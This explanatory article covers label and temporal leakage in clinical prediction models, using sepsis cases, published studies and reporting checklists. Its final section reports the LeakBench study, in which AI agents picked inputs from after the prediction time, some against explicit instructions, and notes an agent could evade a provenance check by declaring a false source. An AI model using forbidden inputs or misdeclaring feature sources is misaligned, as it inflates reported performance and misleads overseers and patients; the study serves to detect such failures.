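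Suppose a woman with early sepsis arrives on a ward at 07:00, and her record later contains these entries:

| Entry | When it happened | When staff could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.9 °C | 08:00 | 08:05 |
| High white blood cell count | Blood drawn at 08:15 | 10:20 |
| Order for a blood culture | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Order for an antibiotic | 11:30 | 11:30 |
| Bacteria found in the culture | Blood drawn at 11:10 | 15:00 the next day |
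| Diagnosis code for sepsis | Filed under the whole stay | After discharge |

The developer first has to decide when the model will make its prediction. The hospital wants a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, so suppose the model runs two hours after each patient arrives, which is 09:00 for this woman. This rule can be applied to every patient, unlike "an hour before the first antibiotic", because some patients never receive one.

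*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a related mistake. Developers often use only the record from admission to onset for patients with sepsis, but the whole stay for everyone else. Patients tend to come off a ventilator near the end of a stay, so their removal from it would be recorded mainly for patients without sepsis, and a model could use it to identify them.

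The next step is to record when each entry became visible. A database may file the white cell count under 08:15, but nobody could see the result until 10:20. Of the six entries, only the temperature was visible by 09:00, so the model may use only that. A research database may not store these delays. Yang and colleagues suggest running the model silently on the hospital's live data, which shows whether inputs arrive late or not at all.

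The safe choice is to leave out any entry without a reliable time. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, leaves out MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes for this reason. The researchers also found a leak in an earlier version of their model, which stored the total length of the stay alongside age and sex. Every patient had stayed at least 48 hours, and longer stays were associated with death, so the model was using information from after the first 48 hours. They removed the length of stay and replaced all their earlier results.

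An input that combines several entries should take the latest time among them. For example, if a temperature is visible at 08:05 and a white cell count at 10:20, "fever with a high white cell count" isn't available until 10:20. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, automates this check. Its software computes the latest timestamp among the records used for each group of features and stops the run if that time is later than the time of the prediction.

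The software also deletes later records from every source before it combines the data. If a developer instead calculated the woman's highest temperature over her whole stay and then cut the data at 09:00, the result could include a fever from the next day. For hospital data, this check would have to use the time at which each entry became visible to staff.

The label may use later information, because the model is supposed to predict something that hasn't happened yet. The next day's culture result can help establish that the woman had sepsis. But the label shouldn't depend on whether she received treatment. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually apply it, requires that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If her doctors had missed the infection, she would be labeled as not having sepsis, and training would teach the model to give patients like her a low score.

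A label derived from orders also makes the task too easy if the model receives the same orders as inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* describes an equivalent problem in autism screening, where some public datasets derive the label from a questionnaire and also include the answers as inputs. A model trained on them can perform well by learning how the questionnaire is scored.

Alternatively, clinicians can review the charts of a sample of patients, including some who were untreated. This helps only if the charts contain enough evidence. Without a culture or measurements of organ function, reviewers may be unable to tell whether an untreated patient had sepsis. Yang and colleagues accept labels that depend on clinicians' decisions as legitimate targets, provided developers explain what the labels mean.

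### What remains after deleting the drugs

If the hospital runs the model every hour instead, the antibiotic order is already in the woman's record by her 12:00 prediction, so checking dates won't remove it. The developer could delete every drug column. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, lists medications, procedures and billing codes that follow from a diagnosis as typical leaks in health records.

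If the developer deletes the drugs, the culture order from 11:00 remains. If the developer deletes the orders too, the record may still show that a nurse has taken the woman's temperature every 15 minutes since 10:45, whereas most patients on the ward have theirs taken every four hours. There may also be a note asking a doctor to review her for infection. All of these entries were visible before noon and reflect the staff's suspicion that she had an infection. For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn that removing orders alone is not enough.

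*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that developers need more than the "no time machine rule", the common advice not to use information from the future. The attempts to mask discharge terms showed that notes are particularly hard to clean. Cho and colleagues add that writing habits vary between clinicians and hospitals, so a fixed list of forbidden words may work less well elsewhere.

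A stricter option is to keep only the measurements that staff take from every patient on a fixed schedule. For the woman, this might mean keeping her temperatures from 08:00 and 12:00 and discarding the extra readings, so that the number of readings no longer reflects the nurse's concern. This also removes real information about her temperature between those times. Treatment can still affect the remaining readings, for example if someone gave her paracetamol at 11:00 and her fever fell.

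### Patients who receive treatment at once

Another way to exclude treatment is to train only on the period before it starts. But patients whom doctors treat immediately then contribute little or nothing to the training data, and these are often the most obviously ill. In the following invented example, doctors treat some septic patients before the model's first prediction, and the developer leaves those patients out:

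| | Severe signs | Mild signs |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with sepsis | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| Septic patients treated at once | 75 | 5 |
| Patients left for training | 25 | 95 |
| Patients with sepsis among those left | 5 (20%) | 25 (26%) |

A model trained on the remaining patients would associate severe signs with a slightly lower risk. In a busy hospital where patients with severe signs wait for treatment, it would estimate their risk at 20% when the true risk is 80%.

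A milder form of the problem occurs when the model makes a prediction every hour. A patient treated after twelve hours contributes twelve predictions to the training data, while one treated after an hour contributes only one. Developers can correct this by giving each patient the same total weight, but weighting can't make up for patients who have no untreated period in the data.

A study of patients with paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, shows how excluding early cases can distort the data. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models*, used data from the first 12 hours in hospital to predict later sepsis. They excluded anyone who met the Sepsis-3 criteria during those hours. Of the remaining 579 patients, 226 later developed sepsis (39%, although the paper prints 29.78%). These are the treatments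 the two groups received early in their stay:

| Early treatment | Later sepsis (226 patients) | No later sepsis (353 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 0 | 13 (3.7%) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 1 (0.4%) | 16 (4.5%) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 15 (6.6%) | 100 (28.3%) |

A model given these columns could learn to predict a lower risk of sepsis for patients on ventilators. The study's exclusions are a more plausible explanation for this pattern than a protective effect of ventilation. A patient who needed a ventilator and also had an infection would often have met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours and been excluded, so the ventilated patients who stayed in the study were mostly those without an infection. Song and colleagues attribute the absence of early antibiotics in the sepsis group to the study's design.

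They left all treatments out of their main model, which had an AUROC of 0.687 on held-out patients from the same database. On 67 patients from a Chinese hospital, the AUROC was 0.715, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.85 by a standard approximation. Leaving out the treatments prevents the model from using the reversed association, but the excluded patients are still missing from the data.

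Pneumonia was one of the two most influential predictors. The team restricted every input to the first 12 hours, but MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes have no timestamps. If the team used those codes to identify pneumonia, some of the infections could have begun after the first 12 hours.

Developers can avoid much of this selection by making the first prediction before almost anyone has received treatment and keeping every patient in the data whatever happens next. Brann, Sterling and colleagues did this in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024), with 1,059,386 visits to four emergency departments. Their model made its prediction at triage, the brief first assessment by a nurse, using the patient's age, sex and vital signs and the nurse's one- to three-sentence description of why the patient had come. Its AUROC was 0.94.

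The team also divided the septic patients by whether staff ordered sepsis screening or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage:

| | Septic patients | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff began screening | 1,671 | 1,630 (97.5%) |
| Staff did not begin screening | 2,150 | 1,635 (76%) |

The 76% is the more useful figure for a tool meant to find sepsis that staff have overlooked. It is good evidence that a model can find many of these patients from information available at triage. In doing so, the model also flagged 15% of patients without sepsis, so only 18% of the flagged patients had it. Members of the team worked for Vital Software.

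The gap between 97.5% and 76% has at least two possible causes. The patients whom staff screened may have been more obviously ill. The nurse's note may also have expressed a suspicion of sepsis, which the model could repeat. Comparing the model within each group to a version that receives no notes would help distinguish these explanations.

Treatment can still affect the label even when a model makes its prediction early. If a doctor gives antibiotics soon after triage and they stop an infection before it damages any organs, the patient will count as never having had sepsis.

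### What the research checklists ask

Two widely supported checklists cover the timing of inputs. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report when publishing a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging a model's quality and the risk that its measured performance is biased. Oakden-Rayner and Singh, who helped expose the problems with chest drains and Epic's sepsis model, co-authored both.

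| Topic | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model's intended users and its place in the patient's care | Whether the inputs and their timing suit the intended use |
| Inputs | How and when someone measured them | Whether they are available when the model is meant to be used |
| Outcome | How and when someone assessed it | Whether someone assessed it without using the inputs |
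| Treatment | Which treatments patients received and how the study handled them, if relevant | No separate question |

The PROBAST+AI question about availability should help assessors identify a model that uses discharge codes to make predictions during the same hospital stay. The question about the outcome should help them identify a sepsis model that has antibiotics in both its inputs and its label. But a "no" answer doesn't automatically lead to a high-risk rating, because Moons and colleagues leave that decision to the assessor.

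The checklist is less certain to catch the hypertension model from Maine. The prescriptions were already in the record, so an assessor could answer "yes" to the question about availability and would have to think about the model's purpose to see the problem. PROBAST+AI also has a question about data leakage, but it defines leakage only as data from a model's development ending up in its evaluation.

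TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, and according to Collins and colleagues it doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A paper could therefore follow it and still use codes assigned after discharge, as long as it reports doing so. A careful reader could then see that the model depends on information that doesn't exist before treatment.

Neither checklist covers whether an input exists because a clinician already suspected the disease, or requires separate results for patients who haven't yet been treated. Yang and colleagues propose that developers trace and report where each important input came from, such as routine monitoring, a clinician's suspicion or a standard protocol. For a tool meant to work before clinicians suspect a disease, developers would also report its performance before the first recorded sign that clinicians had recognized the disease.

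### When AI agents build the model

AI agents are beginning to choose the inputs for clinical models. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents would use information from after the time of prediction. The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. In the main experiment, each agent inspected simulated admissions, then chose the inputs and the type of model. Because the team had created the data, it knew which inputs were invalid at admission: length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose later.

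The table shows how many of ten runs used at least one invalid input. The team tested two older models in August 2026 and two newer ones in September, when it ran only the first two conditions:

| Instructions to the agent | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the AUROC, with no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
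| The same, with a warning that software will check for leaks | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Maximise the AUROC, with feedback from the software and a chance to revise | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first condition, nobody had told the agents when the hospital would use the prediction, so Bao and colleagues describe the result as a badly specified objective, not a violation of instructions. A program with no language model also chose invalid inputs. It added whichever input most improved its score, and it selected all three kinds of invalid input in all ten runs.

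One explicit instruction was enough to prevent the error in every observed run of the two newer models. Each model had only ten runs, so its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The older models' failures under the same instruction are harder to interpret because the team lacks full logs of those runs. The models, their interfaces and the test software also changed between August and September, so the results don't establish that newer models are better at following the instruction.

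Claude Fable 5.1 used no invalid inputs with or without the instruction, but the team reports only a single chat run. In an earlier run, Claude had combined an invalid input with others to create a new feature.

These errors are hard to detect from the usual score, the AUROC. On 430,731 real admissions in MIMIC-IV, invalid inputs raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. The program without a language model still chose every invalid input when it was set to maximise the second measure.

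A list of forbidden column names was a poor defence. It caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after the team gave the invalid columns harmless-sounding names, such as "severity index" for "length of stay". Clear names may still help an agent avoid the error. In a small test with a locally run language model, three of five valid runs used an invalid input under the original names, compared with all five under obscure or misleading names.

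Checking each feature's origin worked in all ten runs, regardless of what the features were named. The software traces each feature to its original columns and rejects the feature if any of those columns was unavailable at the time of prediction. It also rejects a combined feature if the agent hasn't declared its sources. Removing the rejected features and retraining the model fixed the leak without giving the agent feedback or a chance to revise. However, an agent could evade the check by declaring a false source.

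Clinical experts haven't yet validated the rules for deciding which inputs are invalid, and at least one rule is doubtful. For records from Chinese hospitals, Bao and colleagues allow a model that predicts at admission to use any diagnosis marked as present on admission. But in the US data behind *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, hospitals finalised diagnosis codes only after discharge. If the Chinese hospitals do the same, a model running at admission would not have these coded diagnoses.

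The experiment mainly tests for temporal leakage. A run counted as a failure if it used either procedures, which are traces of treatment, or length of stay, which is not. The 10 out of 10 result therefore doesn't show how often the agents relied on traces of treatment. The check also compares only times, so a model could use a blood culture ordered an hour before its prediction and still pass.
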